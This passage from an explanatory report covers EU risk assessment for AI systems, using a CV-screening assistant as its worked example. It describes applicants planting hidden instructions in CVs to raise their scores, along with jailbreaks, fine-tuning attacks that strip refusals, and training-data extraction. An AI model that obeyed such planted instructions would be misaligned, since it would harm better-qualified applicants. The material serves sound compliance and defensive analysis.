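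Both rates are for one application to one employer. If attempts were independent, an applicant who sent the same CV to 20 employers that use the assistant would have about a 56% chance of at least one success at the 4% rate, and about an 18% chance at the 1% rate. Neither rate would apply to a version that could send e-mails, because the test did not measure what else a planted instruction might make the assistant do.

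## How a safety risk assessment is produced

The software company needs more than the 1% success rate for planted instructions to decide whether the recruitment assistant is safe enough to sell. It also has to estimate how many applicants these attacks would harm, compare that number with a limit it has set, and record its reasoning so that an authority can check it. The draft European standard for this work, prEN 18228, sets out a sequence of steps for meeting the AI Act's duty to manage risk.

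iTeh Standards offers a free sample of the May 2026 draft. It contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, but Clauses 4 to 12, which hold the requirements, appear only as headings. The sample therefore gives the order of the steps and the meaning of the main terms, but not how demanding each step is.

The draft may still change. DIN set the German comment period for 11 September to 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. That date is probably optimistic. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and did not get enough support in its enquiry. CEN and CENELEC published it almost six months after that enquiry closed. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a method for use until the European standards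 are ready, based on the international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000, among others.

### From intended purpose to harm

The provider starts with the intended purpose, which the draft defines to include promises made in sales material. If the provider advertises the assistant in a brochure as suitable for "any vacancy", it can't easily limit its assessment to office jobs.

The next step is to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional or accidental and can also result from interaction with other software. For example, an employer might connect the assistant to a program that rejects everyone who scores below 60. No recruiter would then see those applications, so the company could not rely on recruiters to catch mistakes.

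The provider then looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. The sample doesn't define "risk scenario", but the term presumably means the events that lead from a hazard to a hazardous situation. For the assistant, the hazard is text in a CV that the model may follow as an instruction. In the scenario, an applicant plants such text and the model raises their score. The hazardous situation arises when the assistant ranks that applicant against others for the same job, and the harm occurs when a better-qualified person loses a place on the shortlist.

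This last step can be uncertain because the draft defines harm as damage to someone's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and not every loss clearly fits. A leaked medical record clearly qualifies because it interferes with the person's privacy, even if they lose nothing by it. Losing an interview to someone who cheated is harder to classify. The company could cite the right to engage in work in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it would be wise to treat the loss as a harm even though a court might disagree.

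Job applicants can also count as a vulnerable group, because the draft includes people whose livelihood depends on a system's decisions and mentions job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability. The company should therefore consider whether a mistake that would annoy someone with a job could be serious for someone who has been unemployed for a year.

Bias is an obvious hazard in hiring, but a provider may need a second standard to address it properly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias, among those that prEN 18228 makes binding by reference. But the May draft of prEN 18228 names only the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

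### A worked entry

In the draft, as in the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability includes how often people are exposed to the hazardous situation and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For planted instructions, the company can estimate the yearly number of cases as

$$\text{cases per year} = N \times q \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of applications, $q$ the share with a planted instruction and $s$ the share of those that succeed. The entry in its records might look like this, with illustrative figures throughout:

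| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A better-qualified applicant loses a place on the shortlist | Hazard workshop |
| Severity | Moderate: a lost chance of a job, which the person will rarely discover | Judgement of three recruiters and a job-seekers' group |
| Applications | 50,000 a year | Usage records |
| Share with a planted instruction | 0.5%, or 250 a year | 10 found in a random sample of 2,000 |
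| Success without the control | 4%, or 10 cases a year | 40 of 1,000 test attacks |
| Acceptability criterion | At most 3 cases a year | Management decision, made before the test |
| Control | One model copies the CV into a fixed form, and another scores the form | Design record |
| Success with the control | 1%, or 2.5 cases a year | 10 of 1,000 new test attacks |
| Verdict | Acceptable with the control | Comparison with the criterion |

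The calculation assumes that recruiters never notice a manipulated application. If they caught one in five in time to restore the displaced applicant, the estimate would fall from 2.5 to 2. The company should claim that reduction only if it has tested whether recruiters catch these applications, because the hidden text may not be visible on their screens.

### Where the criterion comes from

The draft requires a criterion but names no acceptable level, so the company chose the limit of 3 cases itself. The definition of acceptable risk refers to "the current values of society", which a software company is poorly placed to determine alone. A note in the draft recommends consulting affected people when setting criteria, and the contents list includes an annex of about a page on objective evidence for the criteria.

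One reasonable starting point is the process the assistant replaces. If recruiters who read every CV themselves gave about 3 undeserved places a year to applicants who had lied, the company could argue that the assistant should do no worse. The company would need data on those recruiters and would still have to explain why the old level was tolerable.

The company also has to decide whether to set the limit as a number of cases or as a rate. If it doubled its sales, the same assistant would produce 5 cases a year and exceed a limit on the number, although no individual applicant would face a greater risk. A limit of 3 per 50,000 applications would avoid this, but it would let the total grow without bound. Using both seems sensible, because the rate limit would protect individuals and the limit on the total would prompt a review as the product spreads.

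Whichever it chooses, the company must fix the criterion before it sees the result, as with its 5% limit on changes of order.

### How one wrong number changes the verdict

The 0.5% is the least reliable number in the entry. If it is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the verdict changes:

| Share of applications with a planted instruction | Cases a year without the control | Cases a year with the control |
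|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 20 | 5 |
| 2% | 40 | 10 |

With the control, the break-even point is 0.6%, which leaves the company very little room for error. Even with the control, the assistant would fail at the roughly 1% that *ResumeShield* cites, and at 2% it would reach more than three times the limit. At 0.125%, it passes without the control.

Sampling error alone could eliminate that margin. Ten planted instructions in 2,000 applications give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24% to 0.92%, or 1.2 to 4.6 cases a year. The 1% success rate is also based on only ten events, and combining the two uncertainties gives a range of roughly 1 to 6 cases a year. The company can also count only the instructions it recognises. If its search missed half of them, the true share of applications containing planted instructions would be 1%.

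The entry needs a source for every number because an auditor who sees only "0.5%" can't tell whether it came from a count, a news article or a guess in a meeting. If the entry gives "10 of 2,000, office jobs, spring 2026", the auditor knows how to check the figure and when it might be out of date. The verdict for this entry is probably "acceptable on current evidence, by a narrow margin", with a larger sample as the next task.

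Even if the estimate of 2.5 cases a year is correct, it is an average. If cases occur independently, about one year in four will have four or more, so the criterion should specify whether it limits the expected number or the actual count.

### Tests, controls and residual risk

Under the draft, a test plan is a written document that states the tests' purpose and how and when the provider will run them. For this entry, the plan would state what the testers know about the assistant, how many test attacks they will make and what counts as success. The test reports then provide what the draft calls objective evidence, or data that support the truth of a claim.

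When a risk is too high, the provider applies controls in the order set by the AI Act, starting with design. The fixed form is a design measure because it keeps the CV's text away from the scoring model. An alert for suspicious files would come next, and a warning to recruiters last. A provider that meets the criterion may still have to do more, because the Act also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If a cheap change to the form could lower the 2.5 to 1, the company would need a good reason not to make it.

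Controls can also cause harm. The form prevents 7.5 cases a year, which is 0.015% of all applications. A test on 2,000 clean applications has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so if the form caused more mistakes than it prevented, the test could easily miss it. The company would learn more by running the same applications with and without the form and reading every case where the decision changed. The form should have its own entry in the records.

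The draft has separate headings for judging the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system. Without the overall check, a provider could get a large risk accepted by splitting it into many small ones. If the company had 12 entries, each with 2.5 displaced applicants a year and a limit of 3, every entry would pass even though 30 people a year would lose a place.

### The risk management file and Annex IV

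The risk management file is the set of records that this process produces. Much of it goes into the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV of the AI Act lists in nine points:

| Annex IV | What the documentation must contain | What the company can take from its file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description, intended purpose, version and instructions for use | Intended purpose and the version tested |
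| 2 | Design and development, third-party components, data, tests and cybersecurity | Test plan, signed test reports and the design of the fixed form |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Hazards, misuse and results by group |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why it counts undeserved shortlist places |
| 5 | The risk management system | Criteria, estimates, controls and residual risks |
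| 6 | Changes over the lifecycle | Entries it revised after an update |
| 7 | Harmonised standards, or the solutions the provider used instead | Reasons for its own methods |
| 8 | The EU declaration of conformity | Nothing directly, but the declaration relies on the rest |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring after sale | Which numbers to check, such as the 0.5% |

Point 7 will take the most work while the standards are unfinished.

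Employers will not normally see the file. The draft distinguishes technical documentation from the documents that accompany a product, such as the instructions for use. An employer might therefore read that the assistant "resists manipulated CVs" and not learn that this claim depends on 10 findings in a sample of 2,000. The company should also put the main assumptions in the instructions for use, especially because an employer that attracts many technically skilled applicants may receive a much higher share of CVs with planted instructions.

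### The Safety and Security Framework

The developer of the language model writes different documents. Developers of the most capable models can follow the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which requires a Framework for the company and a Model Report for each model. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

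The Framework describes how the developer will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must cover at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The Framework also contains the following:

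- the safeguards the developer would need at each tier
- an estimate of when it expects a model to exceed the highest tier it has reached so far
- the points during development at which it will run lighter tests
- any process by which governments or other outsiders influence its decisions
- the people responsible for managing risk, and the procedure for updating the Framework

The developer must review the Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

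Like prEN 18228, the Code lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. The developer must justify its criteria and add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that its tests understate the model's abilities or that someone gets around the safeguards. The Code does not fix the size of the margin. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a model that helps novices complete 50% of the steps of a dangerous task, and its own tests measure 40%. The 10-point margin would be adequate if outside experts usually got similar results, but too small if their results were usually 15 points higher.

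*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that mature safety-critical industries distinguish the risk before safeguards from the risk after them, and use explicit methods to set tolerable levels of risk when judging what is acceptable. Capability tiers are unusual criteria because they mainly describe the model before safeguards. A developer can use a tier to decide when safeguards are needed, but needs a further argument to show that its safeguards are strong enough.

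The two documents also use "state of the art" differently. In prEN 18228 it means generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research, while in the Code it means the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. So a test method from a paper published last month might be optional for the software company but expected of the model's developer.

### The Model Report

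The Model Report applies the Framework to one model. In its central part, the developer justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and identifies foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer also explains how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

The supporting evidence includes every relevant test result, how the developer ran and scored each test, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are enough to show what a test looked like, but they will usually miss an uncommon failure. If 1% of outputs were dangerous, five random examples would include a dangerous one only about 5% of the time.

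The report must also contain the model's system prompt (the instructions it receives before a user writes anything), the limits of each safeguard, available reports by outside evaluators, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. The developer must normally send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim report. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months.

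The public may see much less, because the Code requires developers to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can also remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. The software company therefore can't expect to read the full Model Report for the model its assistant uses.

### What the Code asks of safeguards under attack

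The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to remove its refusals. The developer has to take its release strategy into account, so it can't rely on refusal training alone if it plans to publish the weights.

The more a decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. The developer must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has already bypassed it, and how likely it is to weaken in future. Testers who measure dangerous abilities must be at least as good at drawing them out of the model as the people who might misuse it. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and generally requires independent evaluators as well as the developer's own team.

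The Code sets no attack success rate, number of attempts or cost that counts as "sufficiently robust". It is much more specific about theft of the model's weights, where developers must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It has no equivalent for jailbreaks. Compared with that budget, the $58 that FAR.AI estimated for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would look far too low, and even $14,000 would seem low. The two budgets need not be equal, because a thief who copies the weights gains more than a user who gets one forbidden answer. But a stated budget for jailbreaks would at least let the AI Office compare developers' claims.

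### Tracing a system card's conclusion

System cards are the most detailed public documents for many models. Anthropic concludes that Claude Opus 5.5 resists hidden instructions about as well as Opus 5, or better. Because this is a comparison, its value depends on how well Opus 5 resisted them.

In the July card, the attack success rates for Opus 5 were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the rate within 15 would have been about 3%. The lower figure suggests that the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, and that a company whose product resembled those scenarios would face a higher attack success rate than the average.

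These results support only the conclusion that few attacks of the kinds Anthropic tested succeed within 15 attempts. They provide little evidence about a planted instruction to give a better score. *On Task, Off Track* reports a more relevant figure, a 3.4% first-attempt success rate for attacks that seek a wrong result close to the user's task.

Suppose the software company built the assistant on Opus 5 and copied a published rate into its risk entry. With 250 attacks a year, a rate of 0.2% gives 0.5 cases a year, which passes easily, while a rate of 3.4% gives 8.5, which fails. Both rates are for the same model, and neither comes from a test on CVs, so the company still needs its own test.

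### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. A risk management file can hold hundreds of records, and a safety case explains how together they support one conclusion.

For planted instructions, the top claim might be that they will displace no more than 3 applicants a year. The company could support it with four smaller claims:

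1. Employers receive at most 300 applications a year with planted instructions.
2. At most 1% of these succeed.
3. The test attacks were at least as good as those of real applicants.
4. The version the company tested is the version it sells.

The first two claims give the limit of 3, and the confidence intervals show that the evidence for both is uncertain. The third claim is probably the weakest because it concerns people the company has never met, and it would be easy to overlook in a table of test results.

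*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument for the safety of advanced AI: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model can be trusted not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the simplest, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient, and that argument is only as strong as the attacks used to test them. The Code does not use the term "safety case", but the justification in the Model Report serves much the same purpose.

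The main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. He concluded that people had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

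Defenders reply that the bias comes from how organisations write the argument, and that organisations can counter it. Authors can list what would prove them wrong, as the Code requires, and someone else can be assigned to attack the argument. The Code treats its rules on responsibility as met if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the Code's commitment that most needs clarification.

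These remedies help only if the critic can stop a release. Under the Code, a developer can proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones, finds none, and accounts for the extra uncertainty. The critic may therefore be a colleague of the people who want the release.

The other common objection is that safety cases rely on invented probabilities. Nobody has data on how often a language model leads to a biological attack. If an analyst multiplies five guesses and each is too low by a factor of two, the result is too low by a factor of 32, yet it may look as precise as a measurement. One reply is that every decision to release a model involves a judgement about probability, and that a written guess is easier to challenge than an unspoken one. Another is that a safety case doesn't need a single number. The Code accepts ranges and qualitative ratings such as "moderate",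 although a rating can be based on the same guess without showing it.

The objection is much stronger for rare catastrophes than for the recruitment assistant. The software company can count applications and planted instructions, so its estimates will improve as it collects data. A developer assessing biological misuse can measure how long experts need to break a safeguard and whether the model helps novices with particular tasks. The developer would do better to report those results and justify a threshold for them than to convert them into an annual probability of an attack.

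## How a privacy risk assessment is produced

Even when the recruitment assistant ranks an applicant correctly, it can harm her, for example by revealing her medical history or letting her current employer find out that she is looking for another job. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a written assessment of such risks, called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In hiring, the employer is responsible for the DPIA because it is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The software company processes the CVs on the employer's behalf, but if it also uses old applications to tune its product, it becomes the controller for that tuning and may need its own DPIA.

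### When the duty applies

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One example is using systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as a basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The decisions don't have to be fully automatic, so an employer can't avoid the duty by letting a recruiter make the final choice.

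In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities also published nine criteria for deciding when a DPIA is required, and advised that meeting two is usually enough. The assistant meets at least three, because it scores people, uses new technology and can keep someone from getting a contract. An employer that skips a required DPIA can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

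### From description to measures

The document starts with a systematic description of the processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree common positions, has drafted a standard form for this. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has separate fields for the data, the purposes, any secondary uses and the means of processing. To fill in the field for secondary uses, the employer would have to ask the software company whether it reuses the CVs. According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, the consultation on the draft ran until 9 June 2026, and authorities throughout the EU should readily accept the format.

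The employer then explains why the processing is necessary and proportionate. Comparing qualifications doesn't require photographs or dates of birth, so the parser can remove them before the text reaches the language model. An employer that gets 15 applications per job may struggle to justify using the assistant at all.

The employer next sets out the risks to applicants, and then the measures to address those risks. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate. Applicants rarely have a representative, but the employer could consult a job-seekers' group.

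If the risk is still high after the measures, the employer must consult its national authority before it starts the processing. The guidance from 2017 limits the duty to these cases. Read literally, Article 36 would require consultation whenever the risk would be high without any measures, which would cover nearly every DPIA. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, can take six more in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. The employer rates the remaining risk itself, so an employer that wants to avoid the delay has a reason to rate it as medium instead of high.

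### Evidence that a model is anonymous

The developer of the assistant's language model probably trained it on web pages that contain personal data. If the model retains that data, the GDPR can apply to the model as well as to the CVs that employers feed into it.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a trained model as anonymous only if it meets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment of both must cover every person in the training data and all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

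The opinion doesn't prescribe particular tests. It advises authorities to check whether the developer's documentation includes:

- any DPIA, or the reasons for not doing one, and the data protection officer's advice
- the measures against identification, with the threat model behind them
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, and its effect on the model
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results
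- what the developer told deployers about the remaining risks

A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

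If a model contains personal data, the EDPB also expects the employer, as the deployer, to assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The riskier the use, the more detailed this assessment should be. The DPIA should therefore record what the employer asked about the model and what answers it got.

### Changes under negotiation

Neither Article 35 nor the opinion had changed by late November 2026. The July amendments described earlier concern the AI Act, and a separate proposal would change the GDPR. The Council of the EU agreed its position on that proposal on 21 October, but according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own.

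Each country currently has its own list of processing that requires a DPIA. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council wants a single EU-wide list of high-risk processing and common templates. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that longer lists of exemptions could weaken the safeguards and reduce the role of prior consultation. This concern seems justified, but a common high-risk list that named the automated ranking of job applicants would make it harder for employers to argue that they don't need a DPIA.

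The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that the Council would narrow the definition of personal data, but Lewis Silkin reports that the definition would stay the same and that a new Article 25a would clarify when data that has codes in place of names counts as personal. Both accounts could be right, because a clarification can narrow a definition in practice. The Paypers also describes a proposed Article 88bis that would make it generally lawful to process personal data for AI. That could help the software company justify tuning on old applications, but a legal basis doesn't replace a DPIA.

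The 2024 opinion relies on anonymity criteria from 2014, which the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would update. Data are safely anonymous if no record is unique to one person, nobody can link the records to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from them. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

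Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. But a company that processes data for someone else has to judge this from that party's perspective, so the software company can't treat CVs without names as anonymous while it scores them for an employer that knows who the applicants are.

The draft suggests checking whether an inference depends on someone's record by comparing versions of the data or model produced with and without that record. If both versions support the inference equally well, the inference comes from general patterns. Several of the technical tests make a similar comparison.

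### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a document if its weights retain enough of the text to reproduce it. In a typical extraction test, testers give the model the beginnings of training documents and measure the share for which it continues with exactly the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). As in a misuse test, they should make repeated attempts with each document. They also need documents the model has never seen for comparison, because any model can complete a stock phrase such as "references available on request".

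Training text can still be extracted from commercial models. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported recovering about 77% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, they recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from GPT-4.1. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The book also appears online many times, which makes memorisation much more likely, while a CV may appear only once. The results show that some commercial models retain training text, but they are weak evidence about whether applicants' data could be extracted.

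The risk of memorisation is probably greatest when a model has many parameters relative to its training data. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, enough for only a tiny part of the text. If the software company then tunes the model on 20,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each (its figures here are again illustrative), the capacity is over 1,400 bits per token, more than enough to store every application. The model may store much less during a short tuning run, but the company should test for memorisation even if the original developer has already done so.

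### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular person's record. This can cause harm even if the attacker already has the record. In the EDPB's example, the data covers members of a rowing club, so anyone who can tell that Alex's record was included knows that Alex belongs to the club. If the software company tuned its model on rejected applications, a successful attack could reveal that someone had applied for a job and been rejected.

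Most attacks work because a model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on. The attacker scores each record and flags those above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen records that it flags. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that testers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, because averages hide attacks that expose a few people with near certainty.

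Suppose the company has 40,000 old applications and tunes the model on a random half. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack flags 3% of the training records. That makes 600 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, so about 97% of the flags are correct. Yet the attack's accuracy over all 40,000 applications is only about 51%, barely better than random guessing.

The 97% also depends on half the records checked being in the training data. If an employer checked 1,000 of its staff, ten of whom were in the training data, it could expect 0.3 correct flags and about one wrong one.

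### Whether membership tests are valid

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers testing privacy attacks have often used old web pages as training records and later pages as unseen ones. A program can often tell the two groups apart by the dates and names in the text, without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that such programs beat the published attacks on standard test sets. Duan and colleagues found in the same year that attacks on the Pythia models mostly did little better than guessing when the training and unseen records came from the same sources.

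In a 2024 paper that the EDPB lists among its references, Zhang and colleagues argue that standard membership attacks can't prove that a developer trained on someone's data. They say an attack's false-positive rate should measure how often it would flag a record if the developer had not trained on it. Measuring that requires a second model trained without the record, which an outsider can't build for a commercial system. They consider long verbatim extracts from the model better evidence, along with tests that use specially made records inserted into the training data at random.

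An attack may also have failed because it was weak. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues ran a much stronger one, using many reference models trained on different selections of text. It did better than guessing on models of up to a billion parameters. But under realistic conditions, it scored a training record higher than an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The company can test its own tuned model more fairly, because it controls the data and can divide them at random into training and unseen records. In one comparison in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), most existing attacks flagged 14% to 18% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 10%, where guessing would flag 10%. A baseline that uses only a text's vocabulary flagged 9.7%, which suggests that the training and unseen records were comparable.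 The attacks look weak at this false-positive rate, but the rate is too high for judging the risk to individuals, since it would mean 2,000 false alarms among the 20,000 unseen applications.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what any attack on a trained model can learn about one person's record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A randomised training method $M$ has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

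$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that including the record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $D$ contain the person's record and $D'$ omit it, and let $S$ be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag that person. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

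$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is $2.718\times0.1\%$, or about 0.27%. Larger values quickly weaken the promise:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | almost 100% |

The formula can also show that a claimed $\varepsilon$ is too low. The attack that flagged 3% of the training records implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln(3/0.1)\approx3.4$, ignoring sampling error. If the company had claimed $\varepsilon=1$, it would have to look for a mistake in its code.

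Developers usually provide differential privacy by limiting how much each record can influence each training step and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. A language model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned with $\varepsilon=6.7$, in work published in 2022, scored 87.8% on a language-understanding test, compared with 90.2% without differential privacy. The loss is much larger for a model trained from scratch. Google says its VaultGemma model, released in September 2025 with $\varepsilon\le2$, performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

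Some published values are far higher. The US Census Bureau used a total $\varepsilon$ of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data. In a 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues at Google consider values up to 10 reasonable for machine learning because, in practice, known attacks do much worse than the formula allows. That is a sensible reason to prefer some protection to none, but at $\varepsilon=8$ the company would again be relying mainly on tests.

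A guarantee must also define what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the company's guarantee covered single applications and someone had sent five, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that person would be 5 instead of 1, and the limit would rise from 0.27% to about 15%. The EDPB considers it crucial whether a developer used effective techniques such as differential privacy, but its opinion doesn't set an acceptable $\varepsilon$.

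### Traits, prompts, logs and tools

Differential privacy doesn't prevent a model from inferring traits of people it was never trained on. Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best model they tested inferred details such as location, income and sex from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, an inference based on general patterns doesn't make the model personal data. The inferred trait is still personal data about the applicant, so the employer's DPIA has to cover it.

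Testers measure this risk by removing explicit statements of a trait from CVs, asking the model to infer the trait, and comparing its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. If the largest age group is people in their thirties, at 40% of applicants, a model that gets 42% of age groups right reveals little about applicants' ages, but 75% accuracy would reveal a lot.

Personal data can also leak through prompts, logs and tools. Testers can create invented applicants with unique details, use the assistant normally, and search for those details in other applicants' results, in log files and in anything its tools send out. They then measure the share of test runs with a leak. The DPIA should also record how long each company keeps its logs and what could extend that period. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

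These tests do not replace ordinary security. In 2025, researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the system behind McDonald's hiring chatbot, run by Paradox.ai, through a test account with the password "123456". The system held as many as 64 million application records, and even perfect results on every memorisation test would not have protected them.

### The assistant's two DPIAs

The software company should first ask whether it needs to tune on real applications. Suppose the assistant agrees with the expert panel on 94% of 2,000 applications after tuning on real CVs and on 93.5% after tuning on invented ones, a difference within the margin of error. According to the EDPB, processing personal data is not necessary if a model that doesn't involve it can achieve the same purpose. The company should therefore use the invented CVs, which also remove the risk that tuning exposes past applicants.

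The employer's DPIA covers the use of the assistant. The AI Act requires the employer to draw on the provider's instructions for this, so the company should include its privacy test results in them. For an employer with 2,000 applications a year, the main entries might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

| Risk to applicants | Evidence | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reveals old applications | 6 of 1,000 training CVs extracted, 0 of 1,000 unseen ones | The company tunes on invented CVs | Low |
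| A recruiter sees another applicant's details | 0 leaks in 3,000 runs | A separate prompt for each applicant | Medium |
| The model infers age | 75% of age groups right, against 40% for guessing | The parser removes dates, and accuracy falls to 48% | Medium |
| Logs expose CVs | The contract allows storage for 12 months | Deletion after 30 days | Low |

The second entry is "medium" because, by the rule of three, the leak rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or two people a year at this employer. A disclosed diagnosis could do lasting harm to either person. Removing dates could also make it harder to judge experience, so the company should have the parser replace them with the length of each job, then repeat the accuracy test. With these ratings, the employer would not have to consult the authority, but it should record why the two "medium" risks are not rated "high".

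### Related assessments in the AI Act and California

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess how their use of the system will affect fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it affects, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. If a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already covers a point, the fundamental rights assessment builds on it.

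The duty, as adopted in 2024, applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess the recruitment assistant under Article 27, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though the Act classifies the assistant as high-risk. So the DPIA is the more important document for most applicants.

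California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require businesses to weigh the benefits of risky processing against the harm to people's privacy. This requirement covers automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on hiring. It may not cover an employer whose recruiters understand the assistant's ranking of applicants, review other information and can overrule it. The requirement could still apply to that employer for other reasons, such as using sensitive data or training such technology on personal data.

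| | DPIA | Article 27 assessment | California risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The controller | Mainly public bodies and certain private deployers | Businesses under the state's privacy law whose processing poses a significant risk |
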